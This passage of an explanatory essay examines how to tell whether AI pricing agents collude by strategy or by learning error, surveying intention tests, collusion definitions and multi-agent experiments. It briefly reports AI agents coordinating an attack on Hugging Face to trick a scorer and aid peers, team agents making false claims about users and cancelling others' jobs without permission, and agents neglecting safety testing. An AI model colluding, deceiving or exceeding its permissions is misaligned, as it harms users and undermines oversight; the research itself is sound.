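In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose such a test. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever it did. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would.

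In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. It intends an outcome Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed at the value it takes under π.

Utility measures how much the agent values what happens. The right-hand side is the agent's utility if it is guaranteed the outcome but does something else. If that is at least as good as choosing π, the outcome was its reason for choosing π over the alternative. An agent can have several reasons, so Y may be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that meets the condition. Otherwise, what happens to Alice's car could count as intended merely because it is listed with the insurance money.

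The test covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone else had already done it. This matters for pricing because a seller usually wants its rival's price to be high only as a means to profit.

The idea builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) ask which features of the world an agent acts to affect. Ward and colleagues narrow the question to particular outcomes the agent believes it can cause.

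Because an outsider usually can't see an agent's beliefs or utility, Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They tried it on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that the model gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

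### Price cuts, steady prices and copied prices

The same test works in the two-seller market. For each row of the table, the test is whether the agent would have something at least as good to do if the rival's high price were guaranteed.

| What the agent does | What the tester guarantees | A choice that is now at least as good | Is the rival's high price intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays at 6 because B would punish a cut | B charges 6 whatever A does | 4.5, which earns 40.5 per round instead of 36 | Yes |
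| B has dropped to 4.5, and A cuts to 2 to drive it back up | B returns to 6 next round anyway | 4.125, which earns 34.03 this round instead of 25 | Yes |
| B has dropped to 4.5, and A cuts to 4.125 | B returns to 6 next round anyway | None, since 4.125 already earns the most | No |
| A raises its price to 6 because B's program will match it | B charges 6 whatever A does | 4.5, which earns 40.5 instead of 36 | Yes |
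| B's program copies A's price of 6 | A charges 6 whatever B does | The program compares no alternatives and keeps copying | No |

An agent that cuts its price after a rival's cut may therefore be trying to change the rival's behavior, or only choosing its own best response to the cut. The gap between 2 and 4.125 is easy to notice. If A had cut to 4 instead, it would have given up only 0.03, and a tester could learn little from that.

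When A leads and B copies, A has the intention under the test. Schwartz would put the legal duty on B, whose program is cheaper to fix. These positions are compatible, because A can be the one who aimed at the high price even if B could more easily have prevented it.

The test also separates the three managers who installed the same copying program at shop B. If A were certain to charge 6 anyway, the manager who wanted A to raise its price would prefer a program that undercuts A, so that manager intended A's high price. The manager who foresaw the price rise but only wanted to save time and the manager who never considered prices would both still install the copier. A tester who could ask what each manager would have done under other conditions could therefore tell which of them aimed at coordination.

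The sellers intend to keep a rival's price up, but they don't intend the harm that results, so intent to harm would be the wrong thing to look for. At a price of 6, readers buy four fewer books than at 4. The sellers don't intend to lose those four sales, because they would have even more reason to charge 6 if the sales were lost at 4 too. The same is true of a human cartel that meets in a hotel room.

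The behavioral test is harder to apply to agents that learn. Suppose a Q-learner has come to charge 6 against a rival, B, that punishes price cuts, and the tester then stops its learning and fixes B's price at 6. After a round in which both charged 6, 6 still has the highest value in the program's table, so it keeps charging 6. By the behavioral test, it doesn't intend to keep B's price up. If the tester leaves the learning on, the program will eventually discover that 4.5 now earns more and change its price, which counts as evidence of intent. The verdict depends on whether "the agent" is the finished table or the process that keeps revising it. Harrington's mechanism test avoids this difficulty because it treats the reward-punishment strategy in the finished table as misbehavior whether or not anything intends it.

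Ward and colleagues found a similar case in the coin-collecting video game that Sethi uses as a comparison. The trained agent ignored even a coin placed directly in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places changed course for the coin and passed the test for intent.

A language model is easier to question, since a tester can tell it, for instance, that a contract fixes the rival's price at 6. But the added sentence may also affect the model's behavior in ways unrelated to fixing the outcome. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user, but it is at least as likely that the added sentence made the model notice what the text was about. Mentioning a contract between competitors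 could likewise lead a pricing agent to consider antitrust law. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition fits best where a system adapts sensibly to changes around it, and they consider it unclear how far language models do.

### What researchers call collusion

Even with a good test of intention, researchers would still have to say which joint behavior is wrong. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended and benefits the participants at others' expense. The definition includes tacit coordination that emerges from shared incentives without direct messages, but this kind of coordination may not be secret. For example, two pricing programs can gradually raise their prices by responding to each other's public prices. They have no secret to keep, and they can't hide the coordination if neither program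 represents it.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, leave both secrecy and intent out of their definition of collusion because the harm is the same without them. They call a change from one set of policies to another weakly collusive if it leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off. The change is strongly collusive if both sets are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

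When A and B move from 4 to 6, both sellers gain and buyers lose, so the move is at least weakly collusive. If the market lasts one round, the move is only weakly collusive, because either seller could gain by undercutting the other. If the market continues and both sellers follow the permanent-punishment rule, the move is strongly collusive as long as they care enough about later profits. Strongly collusive coordination is therefore likely to last.

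The weak form covers much ordinary business. If two bookshops share a delivery van and win customers from a third, they both gain at its expense, but few people would call that collusion. The definition also requires a payoff for every agent. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that language models may have no consistent preferences from which to calculate one. They add that agents can switch between the roles of colluder and victim within a single interaction, and that the harm may fall on someone outside the game.

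Rose and colleagues let an outside party, such as a platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, a group colludes if its members communicate and this leads them to take harmful actions. Without communication, they say, agents are only coordinating or cooperating.

Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their condition doesn't require anything close to an agreement. Two pricing programs that read each other's prices meet it, and so do gas station owners who check the prices across the street. The behavior that still counts as innocent is mainly parallel behavior by agents that never observe one another, such as two copies of a program that each arrived at 6 separately.

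The stricter version of Rose and colleagues' definition also requires that the communication cause the harm, so that the agents would have acted differently without it. Rose and colleagues usually settle for a correlation because investigators often can't rerun events. Investigators often can rerun a pricing program, by feeding it an invented price cut as in Harrington's test. Nakamura and colleagues, who measure a team's regret, also infer collusion from behavior rather than intent.

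*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of agents fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and defines collusion more broadly, as undesirable cooperation. Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that "collusion" is just a word for cooperation one dislikes. Suppose an AI monitor catches another agent breaking into a computer and reports it to a human auditor, and they shut the agent down. From that agent's standpoint, the monitor and the auditor have worked together for their own benefit at its expense, which is the weak form of collusion. Developers also train agents to divide up large coding projects, and an agent that is good at this already has most of the skills it needs to collude.

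This argument shows that every definition needs a judgment about whose interests count, but not that the judgment is arbitrary. Competition law openly relies on such a judgment when it requires sellers to set their prices independently, and a company makes one when it tells its agents what they may do. The argument also doesn't affect the test of intention, because whether A holds its price at 6 in order to keep B at 6 is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on whether someone approves of the result.

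Developers' own rules mostly concern what a model knowingly does. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to aid or collude with other AIs, including copies of themselves, in unsafe behavior. Aiding another agent usually requires some idea of what it is doing, so the rule fits a model that joins a plan better than one that drifts into a pattern. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. A pricing agent that keeps its price at 6 because its owner told it to maximize profit is pursuing such a goal. The owner is satisfied with the result, although it harms the owner's customers.

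Rules and definitions based on aims work best when agents state their aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that no human had intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found from the agents' reasoning that they wanted to trick an automated scorer and help their peers. In one of the environments that Rose and colleagues examined, however, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes had a transcript in which agents stated that they were coordinating.

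### Harm that no agent aimed at

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from intention, so an agent can deserve blame for an outcome it never aimed at. They measure blame by comparing what the agent did with what it could have done:

blameworthiness = (probability of harm with the chosen action − probability with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

A judge sets N, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. Suppose N is 1,000 and a seller skipped a test that costs 200 and would have removed a 30% risk of coordination. The seller's blameworthiness is then 0.3 × (1 − 200/1,000) = 0.24. The probabilities need not be the seller's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug warning by what the doctor should have known, which brings this measure close to negligence.

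The measure gives a strange result for groups. If many fishermen each justifiably expect the others to overfish, each deserves very little blame, because his own restraint would hardly change the chance that the stock collapses. Treated as a single agent, however, the fishermen could easily have prevented the collapse, and their joint blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the individuals.

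Groups of AI agents can also do worse than they could have without any of them being selfish. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other two. When the agents learned that a job had succeeded at the larger service, each could reasonably choose it. But if all nine did, the group completed six jobs when eight were possible. If each agent had chosen the larger service with a probability of 0.81, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The agents had received identical prompts, so none had been instructed to choose differently from the rest.

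Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this kind of failure in teams with a common goal. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

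The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. They repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

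Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Allowing for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure deserves some caution because a language model judged from the transcripts whether the behaviors had occurred, and the researchers had given it each run's result, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

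The coders would easily pass the test of intention. A coder that kept to its own module would have done the same work if the program were certain to miss patients anyway, so it didn't intend for anyone to go untreated. The coders also gained nothing from a victim's loss. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent is often right to stay within its assigned task, since one that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can be dangerous too. They still call the result a failure of alignment, because the same model working alone would have stepped in.

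Their remedy is to change the team's structure. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with one coder who had the authority to change any part of the program for safety. It raised the sepsis score 32 points above the ordinary team's. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and have no common goal. In its 77 scenarios, users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In the team version, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other version, a single coordinator served everyone. The table gives results for two of the five models tested.

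| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code before a deadline: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

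In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and made bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on. But in a third to a half of cases, the agent that placed the order checked out before receiving the message, and it honored the request much less often when that happened.

Few of these failures look like the pursuit of a hidden aim. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues did find worse conduct, including false claims about other people in more than half of the Claude teams' group orders and bookings.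 But they don't claim that this conduct caused the poor results.

Good outcomes also occurred without good aims. GPT and Qwen agents often canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A researcher who looks only at the group's score would prefer the agents that interfered, while one who looks at aims would want to know why they overrode other people's work.

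Both team studies use a single agent as the standard of good behavior. In a market, that standard favors the wrong outcome. A single agent that served both booksellers would charge the monopoly price, and separate agents that competed would earn less, so the measure in *Worse Together* would classify competition as a coordination failure. Competition ranks higher only when the group includes the book buyers, who lose more from the higher price than the sellers gain.

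## Do learning algorithms reach high prices by strategy or by error?

Two learning programs in the two-seller market may both charge 6 because a price cut by either would set off a price war that costs it more than the cut earns. They may also charge 6 because neither has learned that cutting to 4.5 would raise its profit from 36 to 40.5. Buyers lose 28 per round in both cases, so the two cases are equivalent under an outcome test. Under the mechanism test, only the first counts as misbehavior, because the programs deter each other from cutting prices.

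In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. They called the result collusion because the programs produced less than competing firms would. But output fell even further when the programs had no memory and were set to maximize only the current round's profit. Such programs can't punish a rival, so in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues suspected that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

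### The case for strategy

Calvano and colleagues built an experiment that could distinguish strategy from error. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply, and a Q-learning program sets each firm's price. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and each program picks from 15 prices that run from just below the first to just above the second. It bases each choice only on the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each state, a table of 3,375 numbers. Its discount factor is 0.95. It starts by choosing prices at random and does so steadily less often. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

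The collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered the index, but not to zero.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited for a pair of programs to settle, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, then gave it back control. The other program cut its price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 or 4%.

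Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Programs without memory priced almost competitively, and so did fairly short-sighted ones. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and rounding to the available prices could account for about 0.12 of that. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and that this was genuine tacit collusion.

Klein (2021) found something similar when sellers take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, and a seller looks only at its rival's current price before setting its own. Klein's Q-learners also responded to price cuts with cuts of their own, then slowly raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues questioned this setup because software can reprice at any moment and because keeping a price fixed for a while may itself make coordination easier.

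Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel objected that such experiments are unrealistic, especially in their training time. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that reprices once a day, and about 19 months for one that reprices every minute. Costs, customers and competitors would have to stay the same throughout. Calvano and colleagues accepted that the time scale was an open question, but noted that prices start to rise much earlier. It is also unclear how many shops use anything like these programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experiments rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in real pricing.

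### Ways to miss a profitable price cut

Calvano and colleagues argued that the difference between strategy and error matters in practice because firms would quickly drop a program that failed badly at making money. But a firm may not notice the failure if its competitor's program makes the same mistake. If both sellers' programs overlook the same price cut, each earns 36 instead of 32, and a manager who compares profits before and after the installation will see an improvement. The mistake would become apparent only if the other seller used a better program.

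Researchers have since found several mistakes with this effect. Abada and Lambin blamed too little experimentation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their work as showing that the programs reached high prices only when their exploration was limited, even though they remembered too little to carry out a threat. Hansen, Misra and Pai found that programs can also explore but learn the wrong lesson. Two identical programs with no random element always try the same price at the same time. In the two-seller market, a joint trial of 4.5 earns each of them 33.75, less than the 36 each earned at 6, so neither ever learns that it would earn 40.5 by undercutting alone.

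Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied how a program updates its profit estimates. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Suppose A last tried 4.5 when B was charging 4, and earned 31.5. B has since gone up to 6, but A's estimate for 4.5 is still near 31.5, so A stays at 6 and earns 36. If A instead used information about demand to calculate, after every round, what each of its other prices would have earned, it would find that 4.5 would have earned 40.5. Asker and colleagues found that this kind of updating drove prices to the competitive level among programs that maximized only current profit, which means their high prices had come from failing to evaluate the prices they did not charge.

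Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why such errors can persist even when programs experiment independently and at random. Suppose programs A and B can charge only 4 or 6, don't remember past prices, and care only about current profit. While both charge 6, their estimates of the profit from charging 6 stay near 36. A occasionally tries 4, earns 40, and raises its estimate for 4. When that estimate exceeds its estimate for 6, A switches to 4. B's profit at 6 then drops to 24, so B soon switches as well. Now both earn only 32, and their estimates for 4 fall. Because they rarely try 6, their estimates for it still mostly reflect the profitable rounds when both charged it, so both return to 6.

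Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The programs' estimates become linked because each one's profit depends on what both do, and the link pulls them up and down together. The two researchers worked out the mathematics for a game in which Alice and Bob each have $2 and may put it into a pool that grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. Each always earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both invest. For programs that start with the same estimates, cooperation can persist only if the share of random choices stays below

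1 − √((2 − *g*) / *g*).

At *g* = 1.8 the limit is two thirds, so even programs that choose at random half the time can get stuck in cooperation, depending on where their estimates start. Their cooperation is imperfect and comes in irregular cycles. These programs cannot retaliate because they have no memory, but a price series with such cycles might look like collusion interrupted by price wars.

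The error goes away if the program updates all its estimates at the same speed, including those for actions it seldom takes. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such programs learn to avoid any action that always earns less than another. They also show that coupling can produce the high prices in Asker and colleagues' market, and can lead bidding programs in online auctions to divide keywords among themselves. An auction operator could prevent this by giving the programs enough feedback about the bids they didn't make.

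### Testing the punishments

This evidence doesn't show that Calvano and colleagues' programs were making mistakes, because those programs had memory, took later profits into account and reacted to price cuts. Later researchers therefore examined that reaction. Epivent and Lambin forced a program to *raise* its price in the same market, and a price war followed just as it did after a cut. Den Boer and colleagues showed that pairs of strategies can produce the whole pattern of cut, reaction and recovery without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. They argued that a proper test would have to check every possible departure, which they managed for programs choosing between two prices but not for programs choosing among 15.

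For a fuller check, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched off learning and examined the final Q-tables. Prices were again high, at 0.67 on an index that measures the share of the price gap instead of the profit gap. The forced cut again led to a price drop and then a recovery, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

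They then calculated the best plan each program could have followed against its partner's finished table. On average, that plan would have raised its profit by 17.5%. Both programs were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

A program can lose money by cutting its price for one round even when a lasting cut would be profitable. Suppose that B responds to A's undercutting by dropping its price from 6 to 5.5 and keeps it there for as long as A stays low. After a forced one-round cut, A's own table may lower its price further before raising it again, leaving A worse off overall. If A instead charged 4.375 from then on, it would earn about 38.3 in every round, more than the 36 it earned before. Calvano and colleagues always returned the program to its old table after the forced cut, so they could not have found that a lasting cut was profitable. They did notice that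 the program often cut its price again by itself, as if it were taking part in its own punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose a simpler explanation for the recovery. Two finished tables and the last two prices determine the next two prices, so every starting point eventually leads to a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 89% of their pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so prices would return to their old level after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

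Calvano and colleagues argued against this mechanical reading because, after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices even further before recovering. That makes sense as punishment but seems odd for a system that is simply returning to its usual price. The later experiment weakens this argument, because a forced rise to the monopoly price also led the other program to cut in 94% of pairs. This doesn't rule out punishment, since a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price, but it does mean that further price cuts are not specific to undercutting.

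The finished programs also failed to recognize a rival that actually punishes undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted seller that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. The researchers could write a working punishment rule by hand into a table of the same size, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold a better strategy.

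When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test with the learning left on. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before the new partners partly relearned to coordinate over tens of thousands of rounds. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that Q-learners stayed near competitive prices when they faced a language-model agent. A firm can avoid years of costly learning by training its program in a simulator, but the program will then face a rival it did not train with on its first day in the market.

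The programs do punish a price cut, which makes the obvious cut unprofitable, but this doesn't protect the high price against a seller that plans ahead. The two teams disagree about how much this matters. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each program's behavior was a best reply to the other's as long as play stayed on its usual path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found almost no such pairs, and suggest that the earlier check covered only single-step improvements. They also trained their programs differently, stopping after a fixed two million rounds. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how far it would shrink with better training.

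The result also does not cover every Q-learner. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can keep prices high without punishment under some conditions and learn to punish a deviation permanently under others. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly attributes the high prices in such simulations to learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes.

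### When one seller never reacts

Prices can also rise when one seller picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution and ignores a rival that learns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this, and they see neither a threat nor a mistake in it. In their market, customers always buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1, and the competitive price is almost zero. The learner has low regret, meaning that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned.

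Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge anything between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale whenever the random seller's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Its average profit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, so it learns to charge 0.5. Customers pay the lower of the two prices, which averages 0.375.

The random seller can do much better by choosing its odds carefully. Let its chance of charging more than *p* be *c*/*p*, for every *p* from *c* up to 1. The learner then earns *p* × *c*/*p* = *c* at every price in that range, and a tiny change to the odds makes it prefer a price near 1. The random seller usually undercuts it and earns *c* × ln(1/*c*) on average. That average is highest when *c* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns 0.37, and customers pay an average of 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed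 nearly the same figure for markets with up to 200 possible prices, though their proofs guarantee only a much smaller share of the monopoly price.

The effect depends on all customers buying from the cheaper seller. Customers in the two-seller market are less sensitive to price. If B commits to a fixed price and A learns its best reply, B does best at about 4.29, and A then charges 4.07. Random prices don't help B in this market, because A's best reply depends only on B's average price. The collusion index is only 0.16.

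Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues against calling this collusion because collusion requires each seller to have had a reasonable alternative. The learner had none, since it was already pricing as any good program would against a rival whose prices follow fixed odds. Only the random seller is behaving non-competitively. A regret audit would identify it, because it earns 0.37 when it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. Hartline concedes that a regulator may be unable to tell a seller that manipulates the market this way from one that prices naively, and concludes that rules must cover both.

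A similar result requires only a gullible agent, not random prices. When B instantly matches A's price *p* in the two-seller market, A earns *p*(12 − *p*) and maximizes this by charging 6.

If B copies with a delay of one round, A's patience starts to matter. A higher price today costs A sales today and gains it sales tomorrow, when B follows. The price at which A no longer wants to move is

*p* = 12 / (3 − δ).

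With δ = 0, A charges the competitive price of 4. With δ = 0.9 it charges 5.71, and as δ approaches 1 the price approaches 6. So a delayed copier raises prices only if its rival cares about the future, whereas an instant copier raises them regardless.

Delayed copying can also look like punishment. If both sellers charge 6, B copies A's previous price, and an investigator forces A down to 4.5 for one round, then B charges 4.5 in the next round and returns to 6 a round after A does. Compared with staying at 6, A gains 4.5 in the round of the cut and loses 9 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.5. Forcing A's price up instead would distinguish a copier from Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, because the copier would follow the rise, while the Q-learners usually respond to one by cutting their price.

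### Trading programs that take both routes

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both strategy and error in the same simulated market. In this market, a few speculators know what an asset is worth and trade it through Q-learning programs. A large trade by one speculator moves the price against all of them. They therefore earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each could gain for one round by trading aggressively.

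When there was little random trading by others and many investors ignored short-term news, the last price was a good indication of whether everyone had been cautious. Under these conditions, the programs traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a sharp one. This is a *price-trigger strategy*, in which a sharp move sets off a spell of aggressive trading that costs everyone money. The programs learned it by trial and error. Early in training, aggressive trading looked best, but it became less profitable as all of them adopted it. Through occasional experiments, they then found that caution was more profitable in situations where the others were cautious too.

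When random trading was heavy, the programs could no longer tell from prices who had done what, and the trigger strategy stopped working. Profits stayed above the competitive level anyway, because of a bias in how the programs learned. A program that makes a large trade at an unlucky moment takes a heavy loss, sharply lowers its estimate of the trade's value and stops making it, so it never learns that the loss was a fluke. A lucky gain has no lasting effect, because the program repeats the trade and later results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs give up on aggressive trades that are worthwhile. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity," and the trigger strategy "artificial intelligence."

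Both routes made it harder for others to trade without moving the price, and both left prices further from what the assets were worth. Dou and colleagues call both collusion, since their definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that an algorithm could gain by deviating for one round, which would hurt the others. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition.

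The trigger strategy and the bias also differed in ways that an investigator could use. Programs that were more patient colluded more when they relied on the trigger strategy, but patience hardly mattered when the bias caused the collusion. Reducing the amount of random trading strengthened the trigger strategy and weakened the bias.

In a follow-up that Goldstein (2026) presented at the European Central Bank's annual forum, the programs plan ahead as well as react. According to the abstract Luohan Academy gives for *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the market includes investors who chase trends and professional traders with too little money to correct prices. Speculators buy together until a bubble forms, then sell together and take the profit from the trend-chasers. Their cooperation makes prices more volatile. A learning bias toward caution probably wouldn't produce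 this pattern, because the speculators must trade aggressively at one time and exit together at another.

### What each test concludes

Under the agreement test, none of these programs has misbehaved unless the people who deployed them had made an agreement. Under a simple outcome test, all of them have misbehaved wherever prices stay above the competitive level. Kaplow's version is harder to apply because it depends on whether the sellers successfully coordinated. Programs whose estimates rise and fall together have coordinated in one sense, but a court would have to decide whether a shared mistake counts as successful coordination. The other tests give more varied results.

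| What keeps the price high | Mechanism test | Foreseeability test | Aims test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program has learned to make price cuts unprofitable | Misbehavior | Deployer at fault if a reasonable check would have revealed it | Depends on whether the program is still learning |
| Neither program has learned that a cut would pay | Not misbehavior | Deployer at fault if better training was cheap | Depends on whether the program is still learning |
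| One seller uses fixed odds and the other learns well | Not misbehavior | The seller with fixed odds is the likelier one at fault | The learner has no such aim, but whoever chose the odds may have |
| One seller copies and the other seeks profit | Misbehavior if the copying makes cuts unprofitable | The copier is at fault under Schwartz's duty | The profit-seeker aims at the copier's high price |

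The programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined fall between the top two rows. They deter a simple price cut but not a well-planned one. Harrington's definition doesn't specify which cuts the punishment must deter, so a court that used it would have to decide. A sensible standard might be the cuts that a competent rival would actually try, since a punishment that deters those keeps prices up in practice.

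The aims test has a more basic problem with learning programs. To find intent in a Q-learner that punishes, the tester must leave the learning on. But with learning on, a program that was merely caught in spontaneous coupling will also switch to 4.5 once its rival's price is fixed at 6, because Q-learners that keep experimenting learn the best reply to a fixed rival. The tester would then mistake an error of estimation for intent.

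Of the tests for misbehavior, foreseeability depends least on whether high prices come from strategy or error. A deployer can check whether its program passes up profitable price cuts without knowing why it does so. The remedy does depend on the reason, because better exploration and updating correct mistakes but may also help a program learn which punishments work. Calvano and colleagues found that with more thorough experimentation during training, the programs more often played best replies to each other.

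### How to separate them in a deployed system

An investigator can't tell from market data alone whether the programs reached high prices by strategy or by error, because the data usually records only what the programs do when nothing disturbs them. The investigator also needs dated copies of both sellers' programs, and preferably the means to retrain them.

The investigator can switch off the learning and look for the most profitable plan against each program. If no plan earns more than keeping the current price, the rival's responses are holding that price up. If an easy plan earns far more, the price survives because no program has tried it. For a table with 225 states, a computer can find the best plan exactly. For a large neural network, the investigator would have to train another program to exploit it, and a failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since a better program might have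 succeeded. The investigator could then force price cuts and rises, and match the program against unfamiliar rivals, to learn what it responds to and whether its behavior depends on the rival it faces.

Retraining offers a more direct comparison, because the explanations make opposite predictions.

| Change made before retraining | If punishment keeps prices high | If error keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
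| The program can't see past prices | Prices fall | Prices may stay high |
| The program values only current profit | Prices fall | Prices may stay high |
| The program works out what every other price would have earned | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |

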